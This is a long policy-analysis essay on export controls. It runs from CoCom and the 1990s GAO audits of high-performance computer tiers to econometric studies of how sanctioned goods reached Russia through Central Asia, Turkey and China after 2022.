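It argued mainly that licensing almost everything left officials too little time for the few cases that mattered. It also argued that American licences did little good in countries that made equally advanced products. If Washington did not trust the West German authorities to stop a sale to Moscow, licensing only the American goods in West Germany would not solve the problem. The rules on re-exports were especially weak. Independent foreign companies submitted only about 10% of re-export applications, which suggested that many of them ignored the requirement, and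 most CoCom governments refused to help enforce it.

The National Academies panel proposed that cooperating countries adopt common controls on exports to other countries and trade much more freely among themselves. The United States would require licences only for goods on CoCom's list, and only when they were going to a barred country or to one that had not agreed to protect them. This system would still place countries in tiers, but according to how well they controlled their own exports. The panel recognised that a country might stay outside the system and profit by trading these goods without controls. Members would then have to control their exports to that country strictly.

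The panel published a consultant's estimate that the existing system cost $9.3 billion in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The estimate compared the existing system with one in which all CoCom countries ran the same controls, so it measures the cost of being stricter than one's allies, not the full cost of export controls. The panel said that its recommendations did not depend on the estimate.

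A change in the rules for laboratory instruments provides firmer evidence. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the instrument categories from validated licensing, then reimposed controls on many of them eight months later. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7% above the expected level and then fell 12% below it. Nobody measured whether more instruments reached the Soviet Union during those eight months, which would have been more useful for judging the policy.

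Defence officials opposed relaxing the controls. Richard Perle, who had recently left his post as the assistant secretary of defence responsible for export controls, complained that "six years of hard work are threatened by commercial greed" (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 1987). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* argued that the United States paid once to develop a technology and again to defend itself against the Soviet version.

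Defense Department experts had picked out 79 important cases from a pool of 2,000 licence applications, most of which officials had rejected, and estimated that approval would have cost NATO between $7.3 billion and $14.6 billion in extra defence spending over 13 years. The Academy panel asked for the supporting data but did not receive them. It objected that the study had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the same technology elsewhere. A more basic problem is that the sample consisted mainly of direct sales to the Soviet bloc, which the panel also wanted to control, so the estimate does not support requiring licences for sales to allies such as France.

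Congress had already moved partway towards the panel's position in 1985, when it freed less sensitive goods from individual licensing for export to CoCom members. The government expected applications to fall by 15%, but six months later 17% of the applications in the panel's sample were for shipments that no longer needed an individual licence. Exporters either did not know about the change or did not want to risk shipping without one.

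In 1988 Congress ordered a second National Academies study, *Finding Common Ground*, which appeared in 1991, after the Soviet bloc had broken up. It concluded that the conditions on which the controls depended had "changed dramatically". By then the law directed the President to certify CoCom members and cooperating countries whose export control programmes met set standards, much as the first panel had wanted. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, and within two years the United States was sorting countries into tiers for computer exports.

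## Government audits of the computer tiers of the 1990s

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced that it would sort countries into four tiers for exports of powerful computers. The system took effect in January 1996, and congressional committees asked GAO to audit it several times. The audits contain counts that the Cold War records lack, such as how many machines went to each tier and how many of them officials later found in the right place.

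### The four tiers

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like TPP today, takes the length of the numbers into account. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS, according to a 1998 GAO report. The new controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, about five times that score.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
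|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Singapore and Brazil | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for buyers linked to the military or to weapons proliferation, above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Seven, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, with refusal the norm |

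Officials used six criteria to assign each country to a tier, including its weapons programmes and its relations with the United States. They considered the risk of diversion only as part of their assessment of a country's export controls. Hong Kong was in tier 2 and mainland China in tier 3, so a dealer in Hong Kong could buy a 9,000-MTOPS machine without a licence while a civilian buyer in Shanghai could not. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 82 high-performance computers to Hong Kong and 77 to the mainland.

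Exporters selling to tier 3 countries had to judge what kind of buyer they had. A company selling a 5,000-MTOPS machine to an institute in Moscow needed a licence only if the institute did military work. Before 1996, the company would have had to apply in either case, and officials would have made that judgement.

### The controllability framework

The limits drew on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, examined whether controls on computers still made sense after the Cold War. They argued that the policy made sense only if important military tasks required powerful computers, countries of concern had the skill to carry out those tasks, and governments and makers could keep track of the computers.

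Supercomputers had been fairly easy to track in the 1980s. A 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan covered a list of about ten, which were large, expensive and dependent on the maker's engineers. By 1995 the difficult cases were machines such as the Challenge series from the American company Silicon Graphics, which combined up to 36 microprocessors. Customers could add processors themselves, so a buyer could purchase a model below the export limit and later upgrade it past the limit without the maker knowing.

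Goodman and colleagues also considered a machine's size, age, price and sales channels. A small computer is easier to move than one that needs its own cooling system. Older machines have often changed hands, and one maker estimated that customers removed half of its high-end systems within four years. University departments could afford models with a starting price below about half a million dollars, so these models sold in larger numbers. If dealers sold them, no single company could track each machine from the factory to the user.

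The number of machines already installed most influenced how the limit changed over time. A maker can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies said that tracking became difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once enough units were in use for a second-hand market to form. The limit therefore had to rise as popular models became more powerful, whether or not any had been diverted.

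They estimated that in mid-1995 the lower bound for a control threshold, below which governments could no longer control machines, was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They based the upper bound on military uses. One group of weapons research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, which matches the civilian limit for tier 3. A group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance, started at about 10,000, which matches the limit for tier 2.

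In this framework, a large "installed base", meaning the machines already in use worldwide, was a reason to relax the control. Later country caps on AI chips count the computing power that a single country has or would have, and a high total is a reason for tighter limits.

The framework was also partly circular. When the limit rises, companies can sell more models without a licence, and two years later the number of those models in use becomes an argument for raising the limit again. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a related point to GAO, saying that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

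### GAO's objections

GAO reported in September 1998 that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The researchers had assumed that some computers leaked and that stopping the leaks would cost too much, but they had estimated neither the leakage nor the cost. They also had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the machines, although the government had asked them to. The study's principal author said the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000.

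The auditors then looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Of three Japanese competitors, two said they had sold nothing to tier 3, and the third did not provide usable figures. One German company had made several sales there. GAO concluded that tier 3 buyers could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in global markets.

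GAO's finding is consistent with the study. It shows that a Chinese laboratory would have struggled to buy an equivalent computer from a foreign maker, whereas Goodman and colleagues were worried about American computers that a dealer or previous owner might resell. American companies could dominate the market without knowing where their machines ended up.

GAO's auditors had little information about resale and could not establish whether anyone had improperly re-exported computers from tier 1. Exporters had to report the end user of every machine above 2,000 MTOPS. However, one company listed only one reseller although it used several, and another gave the end use of some machines as "resale". German and British officials did not enforce American re-export rules on machines that had left the United States without a licence.

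This gap was large because most of the machines went to tier 1. American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997, of which 2,862 went to tier 1, 885 to tier 2 and 220 to tier 3. If dealers in tier 1 had re-exported 1% of theirs to Russia, Russia would have received about 29 machines that way, roughly as many as the 28 it bought directly. No one could have confirmed or ruled this out from the records.

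The government issued 395 licences for these computers in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997. Exports rose from about 300 machines to 3,330 over the same period, partly because of the rules and partly because ordinary business computers were becoming fast enough to be counted.

### Sales to weapons laboratories

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard wanted to sell a powerful computer to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The US administration turned down Hewlett-Packard's request and a similar one from IBM. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained several high-performance computers from Silicon Graphics. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory, and Silicon Graphics had no licence for the sale.

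Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how this happened. According to press reports, the machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the limit for a military buyer in Russia but below the limit for a civilian one. The head of Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science, and that the company had not known its customer, an institute of "technical physics", was the weapons laboratory under another name. A 1995 Commerce Department directory listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

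A licensing officer would therefore have had a good chance of stopping the sale, but so would a careful salesperson. The government found out because Mikhailov boasted about it. Johnston reports that Gary Milhollin, a critic of the relaxed rules, told Congress that without the boast "we probably wouldn't know about these sales today".

GAO counted 17 computers that exporters had illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 the IBM subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. An American computer made by Sun Microsystems also reached a military-linked institute in Changsha, China, without a licence, after a Hong Kong reseller had sold it to a civilian institute on the mainland.

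The Chelyabinsk sale was possible because of the split within tier 3, which let an exporter skip the licence if it believed a false or incomplete account of the buyer. The sale did not depend on a third country, so more licences for sales to Germany or Singapore would not have prevented it.

The sale's military value is uncertain. The Department of Energy concluded in June 1998 that high-performance computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a ban stopped all nuclear tests. They would help Russia less, since it had long experience of testing, though they could make it more confident that its existing weapons were reliable. A country building its first simple nuclear weapons could manage with personal computers.

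### Advance notice and visits

Congress responded in November 1997 with a provision in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 financial year. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notices to other agencies, and if any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. American officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

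GAO examined the results in September 1999. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters submitted 938 notices. Officials let 828 sales go ahead, objected to 101 and sent back nine notices as incomplete or unsuitable. Of the 101 sales that now needed a licence, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 applications without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. The denials and returns stopped about 9% of the proposed sales, at least in their original form, though some exporters then supplied machines below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

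In 1977, by comparison, officials refused about 0.7% of all licence applications. The higher rate is partly due to which countries were covered, since more than half the notices concerned China. It also suggests that officials find more to question when they concentrate on fewer cases. Officials from several agencies could also use intelligence that exporters lacked. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers, which it said had close ties to the military.

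Nine of the blocked or questioned sales were to buyers that had already received American computers without a licence. Commerce said these made up only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. That percentage is a poor guide to how often exporters had misjudged their customers, because it includes only buyers that tried to buy again and so could miss most of the mistakes. However, four of the nine objections resulted from sanctions imposed on India after its nuclear tests in May 1998, and do not show that the earlier sales were wrong.

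In the first year of the law, exporters shipped 390 computers to tier 3 countries, and officials completed visits to check only 104 of them.

| Destination | Machines exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 |
| Other tier 3 countries | 24 | 7 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

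China refused such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them under certain conditions. It would not apply the agreement to 105 machines shipped earlier. Another 82 arrived afterwards without the Chinese certificate the agreement called for, because American rules did not yet require exporters to get one. The Commerce Department considered it futile to ask to inspect any of these machines.

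All 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two machines to a military user. China bought nearly half the machines but allowed only one check, and a government or company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so these results do not support an estimate of around 2% leakage.

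A favourable visit was also weak evidence of how a computer was being used. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials lacked the specialised training to find out. Experts could have examined the computer's internal records, but this would have been expensive and intrusive. The visits were better at deterring buyers from moving a computer than from running weapons calculations on it.

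Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, though it could not name a case that had suffered. It also warned that the visits would soon become impossible as more machines crossed the threshold. This second concern was reasonable, since GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, published later in 1999, counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for sensitive countries, including 1,924 for China.

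### Higher limits and clusters of ordinary computers

The government raised the civilian limit for tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and to 20,000 in early 2000. In August 2000 it set a single tier 3 limit of 28,000 for civilian and military buyers and raised the tier 2 limit to 45,000. In January 2001 it moved the tier 2 countries into tier 1 and raised the tier 3 limit to 85,000. A year later it raised the tier 3 limit to 190,000.

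Processors were improving too quickly for the old limits to last. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the 1996 limit for a Russian weapons laboratory. Goodman and colleagues had predicted the direction of change but, if anything, underestimated its speed.

The researchers gave less weight to clusters, in which a buyer links many ordinary computers and runs them as one. They accepted that most clusters could not be controlled, but the networks between the computers were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters worked well on problems that split into independent parts and badly on many others, including weather prediction. They therefore based the lower bound on integrated machines.

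Five years later, GAO judged the whole system ineffective because builders had linked readily available parts into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that people in China, India and other places knew how to build them. Clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated. An Indian institution on the Entity List was nevertheless advertising its own cluster design.

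In 1990 the American manufacturer Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then an Indian centre had built the Param 8600, which used up to 64 commercially available Western processors. American exporters cited this as proof that refusing sales merely created a competitor. According to Johnston, supporters of the controls answered that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work. Both claims could be true, but neither side measured the delay.

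A buyer that could build a powerful enough cluster from uncontrolled parts had no need to smuggle a finished machine, and requiring a licence for that machine in every country would only have inconvenienced honest buyers. A wider control would have had to cover the processors themselves, which makers expected to produce by the tens of thousands a month.

GAO also criticised how the government justified the increases. By law the President had to report on every potential military use of computers below a new limit. The August 2000 report covered 22, but the government's own 1998 study had identified 172. The report also relied on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would soon be selling, and manufacturers had an interest in a higher limit. At least one later forecast was too optimistic. The government had expected 32-processor machines to be widely available, but a subsequent GAO audit found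 that only one of ten companies surveyed was selling them, IT World Canada reported.

### The 2007 proposal for countries of diversion concern

None of the tiers singled out countries for passing goods on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (February 2007) gave early notice of a possible rule that would do so, with licence requirements for exports and re-exports to listed "Destinations of Diversion Concern".

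The criteria included a country's controls on goods in transit, its export and re-export laws, its ability to stop diversion and its willingness to cooperate with the United States. According to FreightWaves, a logistics news service, listed countries could face more licence applications, stricter reviews, fewer approvals and more end-use checks. These measures would have addressed the onward sale of goods from countries that were not themselves a military concern, which GAO could not trace in the 1990s.

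BIS named no countries, but lawyers suspected it meant the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a major trading hub close to Iran. The law firm Miller & Company titled its 2007 briefing on the notice *Export Diversion/UAE*. Within about a month, a senior Commerce official, Christopher Padilla, told colleagues in the US government that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a Financial Times article cited by the Export Law Blog. That August, the UAE enacted a law to control exports and re-exports of sensitive goods.

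BIS never adopted the group, and its reasons are unclear. The threat of being listed may have helped persuade the UAE to pass its law, in which case BIS got part of what it wanted without penalising a friendly government. The timing fits this explanation, but the UAE may already have been preparing the law. In any case, a list without the UAE would have been hard to defend to the countries still on it.

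## Trade statistics: how goods were re-routed to Russia after 2022

Economists who study the sanctions on Russia have had much better data than GAO's auditors, who could not follow a computer once a foreign dealer had resold it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and others barred exports of many goods to Russia, while China, Turkey, India and Russia's neighbours in Central Asia and the Caucasus did not. Most of these countries publish their exports by product and trading partner, so economists could check whether goods that had stopped going to Russia directly were now going to its neighbours.

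### Mirror statistics

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion. Economists can still estimate its imports from mirror statistics, which are the exports to Russia that its trading partners report. If Germany records $10 million of pumps leaving for Russia, economists count this as $10 million of Russian imports.

Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonised System, an international list whose six-digit codes cover more than 5,000 products. Portable computers, for instance, have the code 847130. Sanctions often apply to only some of the goods under a code. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) counted 2,182 codes that the EU had sanctioned at least in part by December 2022. One of these codes covers both champagne and prosecco, but the EU barred only champagne. Some of the trade that economists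 count as sanctioned was therefore lawful.

Mirror statistics also miss goods that sellers smuggle or declare for another country. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) cites a comparison of mirror statistics with unpublished Russian customs records, which showed similar trends for most technology goods but not for semiconductors. Mirror statistics are therefore least reliable for chips.

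### Triple differences

A large rise in exports to one of Russia's neighbours does not by itself establish re-routing. The ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024) looked at goods that were critical to Russia's economy or useful to its arms industry. In 2022, exports of these goods to Russia from Turkey, Armenia and three Central Asian countries were 50 times those countries' exports of general goods to all destinations in 2019. This comparison changes the goods, the destination and the year at once, so it does not isolate how much of the increase the sanctions caused.

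Economists separate these influences with a triple-difference design. They compare trade before the sanctions with trade after, suspect countries with neutral ones, and controlled goods with other goods. In this invented example, every trade flow starts at 100.

| EU exports | Controlled goods | Other goods |
|---|---|---|
| To Armenia | 100 → 180 | 100 → 130 |
| To the rest of the world | 100 → 110 | 100 → 105 |

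Exports of controlled goods to Armenia rise by 80% and exports of other goods to Armenia rise by 30%, so controlled goods rise by about 38% relative to other goods (180/130). In other countries, exports of controlled goods rise by 10% and exports of other goods by 5%, a relative increase of about 5% (110/105). Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves an extra increase of about 32% that neither a general rise in Armenia's imports nor higher world demand for controlled goods can explain.

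An innocent explanation is still possible if it affected only controlled goods and only Armenia. For example, Armenian factories that used to buy German machine parts from a dealer in Moscow might now order them from Germany. The design can also underestimate re-routing. Many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, so traders had reason to re-route goods that no government had barred, and the calculation counts that trade as ordinary growth.

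### The route through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

Chupilkin and colleagues applied this design to monthly exports from the EU and the UK between 2017 and 2023, concentrating on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. Before March 2022, exports of the goods that the EU later sanctioned had moved in step with exports of other goods. Afterwards, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 27% for luxury goods, 38% for dual-use goods and 54% for industrial goods. The range is 20–45% if the logarithmic estimates are read directly as percentages, which is an approximation.

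The extra trade appeared in April 2022, and the new routes took two to four months to set up. On the next leg, from the three countries to Russia, exports of dual-use goods more than tripled relative to exports of other goods.

The estimate for dual-use goods on the first leg depends on the statistical method. A calculation in logarithms omits months with no trade and weights small and large flows equally. When Chupilkin and colleagues used a method that includes those months and gives large flows more weight, the extra increase in dual-use goods fell to about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the increases for industrial and luxury goods remained. Many kinds of dual-use goods probably took this route, but their total value may not have grown much faster than that of ordinary goods. The estimate for the second leg was about the same with both methods.

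The route replaced only a small part of the direct trade. The table compares EU and UK exports in March to December of 2022 and 2023 with the average for the same months of 2017–21, adjusted for inflation. The last column shows the rise in exports to the three countries as a share of the fall in exports to Russia.

| Goods | Fall in exports to Russia ($ billion) | Rise in exports to the three countries ($ billion) | Share replaced |
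|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use and military | 28.3 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Industrial and transport | 11.7 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Luxury | 13.3 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Not sanctioned | 11.8 | 1.2 | 10% |
| All goods | 65.2 | 5.3 | 8% |

These shares are upper limits for the route, because they assume that all the extra goods went on to Russia. Dual-use goods have the lowest share, even though Russia's army needed them most. Exporters and banks may have been more careful with them, or traders may have preferred to send them through other places, such as Hong Kong.

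For some products, the route mattered much more. For over 450 product codes, including printers and porcelain tableware, exports to the three countries rose by more than half as much as direct exports fell. For portable computers, they rose by more than direct exports fell. An average across thousands of products can therefore hide a control's failure on one of them.

Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) estimated that at least 26% of pre-war EU exports of banned products still reached Russia through third countries. This is consistent with the 8% from Chupilkin and colleagues, who measured only one group of routes. In the ifo figures for goods with military uses, Turkey, China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates together handled 85% of the indirect trade, leaving at most 15% for all other countries.

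Banks seem to have hindered re-routing. Buyers of some products usually pay by letter of credit, in which a bank in the importing country promises payment and a bank in the exporting country confirms it. Both banks have to check their customers. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 21% for products that depend heavily on letters of credit and an extra 55% for the rest. The two groups of products may differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that the banks' checks caused the gap.

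### Goods lost in transit

About half of the extra exports to the three countries seem never to have arrived. A lorry carrying German engine parts to Kyrgyzstan can reasonably drive through Russia. German customs officers record an export to Kyrgyzstan when the lorry leaves. If the driver unloads in Moscow, Kyrgyz officers record nothing, and there may be no record at the Russian border either, because Russia and Kyrgyzstan are in the same customs union. The trader also saves the cost of a journey to Central Asia and back.

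Chupilkin and colleagues looked for this trade by comparing the exporter's and importer's records of the same flow. The importer's figure is normally close to the exporter's, or slightly higher because it includes freight and insurance. Customs officers also tend to record imports carefully because they collect taxes on them. In 2017–21, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports of one type of vehicle part equal to between 89% and 110% of the exports the EU and the UK reported. In 2022, the share was 30%. For certain engine parts, it fell from 95% to 17% in a year.

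Across all products, the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by about 46% relative to countries that do not border the customs union. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in both 2022 and 2023. For neutral countries that border the union but do not belong to it, the relative fall was only about 7%. Goods must pass a customs post to reach those countries, so it is easier to notice if they never leave Russia. Trade with India, which has no land border with the union, showed no significant increase in missing goods.

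Some of the gap may be due to poor record-keeping in countries whose imports had suddenly surged. Even for goods that the EU had not sanctioned, the ratio fell by 38%. Traders may have been diverting these goods too, because their makers no longer sold to Russia, but overworked customs offices would produce the same result. For sanctioned goods, the ratio fell by an additional 16% for dual-use goods, 20% for luxury goods and 27% for industrial goods. This additional fall is better evidence of evasion, because customs officers in Kyrgyzstan, for example, have no obvious reason to overlook goods more often when the EU has sanctioned them.

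False product descriptions seem to have mattered less. A trader could, for example, have declared a sanctioned non-medical X-ray machine as a dental one, which was exempt. If many traders had done this, exports of unsanctioned goods that closely resembled sanctioned ones should have surged. These goods were slightly more likely to appear in the records for the three countries, but their export value did not rise significantly faster than that of other goods.

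### Restrictions on transit through Russia

At first the EU let exporters send sanctioned goods through Russia to third countries. In February 2023 it banned the transit of dual-use goods and firearms through Russia, as the European Commission announced with the tenth sanctions package. The ban also covered advanced technology, according to the Commission's *Questions and Answers*. There were exceptions for humanitarian and medical needs, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Tenth European Union sanctions package* (2023). In June 2023 the EU extended the ban to goods that strengthen Russian industry.

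A German company could still sell a dual-use machine to a Kyrgyz factory, but had to send it by a route that avoided Russia. Traders therefore lost their easiest excuse for having controlled equipment in Russia, which was that it was in transit to another country. A trader could still take the machine to Kyrgyzstan and then send it on to Russia, but that journey was longer and left an import record.

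In 2023, losses of dual-use goods in transit fell relative to those of unsanctioned goods. Chupilkin and colleagues saw no such change for luxury goods, which the February ban did not cover, or for industrial goods, which the EU left out until June. They concluded that the February ban had meaningfully reduced such losses but had not ended them. From March 2023, extra exports to the three countries also began to shrink for all types of sanctioned goods, slightly faster for dual-use goods.

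In the same month as the transit ban, the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, was pressing other governments to prevent evasion, and middlemen faced a growing threat of secondary sanctions. If officials and banks concentrated on dual-use goods, their pressure could explain part of the difference. The timing and the choice of goods both fit the ban, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of these other pressures.

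Bans on transit also burden honest buyers. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan have no coast, Armenia's border with Azerbaijan is closed, and few land routes between Europe and Central Asia avoid both Russia and Iran. A small importer in Bishkek may have to pay for a long detour or go without the goods.

### Military goods and the tightening of 2024

Chupilkin and colleagues studied goods ranging from ski suits to aircraft parts. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) covers only military goods and compares countries friendly to Russia with neutral ones. After the war began, the friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral ones to export military goods to Russia.

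That estimate includes goods that the friendly countries made themselves. It also records only whether any trade occurred, so one crate counts as much as a hundred containers. Because it compares friendly countries with neutral ones, the gap would widen if neutral countries stopped selling to Russia, even if friendly countries sold no more than before.

Western allies exported more military goods to the countries friendly to Russia. These goods could have been re-exported to Russia, but some may have stayed in those countries. Scheckenhofer and colleagues concluded that weak enforcement had significantly undermined the sanctions.

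In later work with David Torun, they find that direct exports ceased once the EU had closed the early gaps in its bans, but the trade continued through other countries. Scheckenhofer and colleagues estimate that trade costs rose by only 19% until enforcement tightened in early 2024.

Indirect exports ran at between 13% and 24% of the pre-war average up to January 2024, then dropped to 6%, according to *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026). By then the EU had extended its ban to all 42 categories of militarily relevant goods and was putting more pressure on intermediary countries. The drop alone can't establish which measure worked, but it shows that having many neighbours that trade freely did not make the earlier leakage unavoidable. Some of the trade may also have moved into forms that customs figures miss.

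The EU has since used trade statistics to decide which country to restrict. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a third country that passes them on to Russia. It first used this power on 23 April 2026, when it banned exports of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan (Ropes & Gray, *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia*). This moved Kyrgyzstan into the barred tier for those two product groups, while it stayed in the free tier for most others. The EU said it had analysed trade data before deciding (Akchabar, *The EU has imposed restrictions on Kyrgyzstan for the first time*, 2026). The law firm Kinstellar points out that the EU could apply the same analysis to other countries.

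This method is slow. Traders had set up the route within months of the invasion. In October 2023, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) described the surge using figures that ended in December 2022. The EU acted two and a half years after the paper appeared. Governments could move faster, but they cannot see a new route in the statistics until goods have passed along it.

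### New suppliers

Russia also replaced some Western products with goods from countries that had not joined the sanctions. Korhonen and Simola examined machinery and electrical goods from 26 countries that imposed sanctions and 14 that did not. The sanctioning countries' monthly exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell from about $2.4 billion in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023. The other countries' exports of the same products rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion, offsetting well under half of the loss.

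The non-sanctioning countries' exports of sanctioned goods rose by about 30% more than their exports of other technology goods. Their exports of "high-priority battlefield items" rose by about 110% more. This category follows the Common High Priority (CHP) list, the fifty types of goods that Western governments most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. The result hardly changed when Korhonen and Simola left out China and Hong Kong, so smaller suppliers had also shifted towards these goods.

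In dollar terms, however, the non-sanctioning countries' exports of sanctioned technology rose by a third between 2021 and 2023, while their exports of unsanctioned technology rose by about two-thirds, from $0.6 billion to $1 billion a month. When Korhonen and Simola used the method that gives large flows more weight, the extra increase in battlefield items disappeared. Exports of many individual products probably grew quickly but from a low base, so they added little to the total. Their low dollar value may matter less for weapons than for most trade, since a small shipment of the right part can be enough.

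The economists also ran the analysis as if sanctions had begun in March 2021, a year early. This test should have shown no effect, but exports of battlefield items from non-sanctioning countries were already growing about 32% faster than other exports. Russia may have been stockpiling for the war, or trade may have been recovering from the pandemic. The main results stayed much the same when they left out 2020 and 2021, so this earlier growth does not explain the whole increase.

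New suppliers took longer to appear than new middlemen. For dual-use goods and battlefield items, the extra exports from non-sanctioning countries were statistically significant in every month only from July 2023, more than a year after the routes through Central Asia had opened. A trader can redirect a shipment quickly, but a Russian factory that changes its supplier may have to test the new parts and adapt its machines.

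### Disagreement over how much was re-routing

In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) used annual figures up to 2024 to try to distinguish re-exports from sales by new suppliers. Direct EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia were 73% lower than they would otherwise have been, and exports of high-priority goods were about 94% lower. Countries around the Caspian Sea raised their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by 63%, and China, India and Turkey also sold more. Ito judged that most of this increase reflected a change of supplier and that the evidence of re-routing was "nuanced but limited".

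That judgement rests on a test that compares a country's imports of each product from the EU with its exports of the same product to Russia. If Turkey re-exports German pumps, the more pumps it imports from the EU, the more it should send to Russia. Ito found that a 1% increase in imports from the EU was associated with an increase of only 0.02% to 0.03% in exports to Russia. The link was stronger for high-priority goods, at 0.08% for Turkey and 0.09% for India, but still small.

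This test could miss re-routing for three reasons. It uses the intermediary country's import records, so it cannot detect goods that disappeared in Russia on the way there. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that such goods made up about half of the extra trade through their three countries. The test also covers Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan but not Armenia or Kyrgyzstan, where EU exports grew fastest, nor Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. Finally, if a country imports a product mainly for its own use, its total imports may hardly change when traders start sending some of that product to Russia.

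The test can also overstate re-routing, because Ito's equation has no separate term for a general rise in sales of sanctioned goods to Russia after 2022. If Turkish factories sold Russia more of their own pumps, some of that increase could appear as a link with imports from the EU. The small positive results are therefore weak evidence both that re-routing took place and that there was little of it.

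The studies disagree mostly about how much of the trade from large manufacturing countries began in the West, and they agree on most other points. Every study that measured direct exports from sanctioning countries found a collapse. The fall was steepest in high-priority goods according to Ito and to Korhonen and Simola, and in industrial goods according to Chupilkin and colleagues. Every study found that countries outside the sanctions sold Russia more of the barred products. Ito concluded, as did Chupilkin and colleagues, that across all goods, new suppliers replaced more of the lost trade than re-routing did. Scheckenhofer and colleagues found more re-routing, but they measured a larger set of routes, and their study of military goods covered a narrower set of products.

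### China's own production

That question is especially difficult to answer for China, which supplied 51% of Russia's imports of goods important to its economy or arms industry, according to *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey*, issued jointly by EconPol Europe and the ifo Institute. Yet evasion appeared less widespread through China than through Turkey and Central Asia, and growth in China's own production explained at least part of its rising share. According to Chupilkin and colleagues' figures for March to December, China's annual exports of dual-use goods to Russia after the sanctions were $4.3 billion above their earlier average. That is more than twice the extra $1.6 billion of dual-use goods that the EU and the UK sent to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

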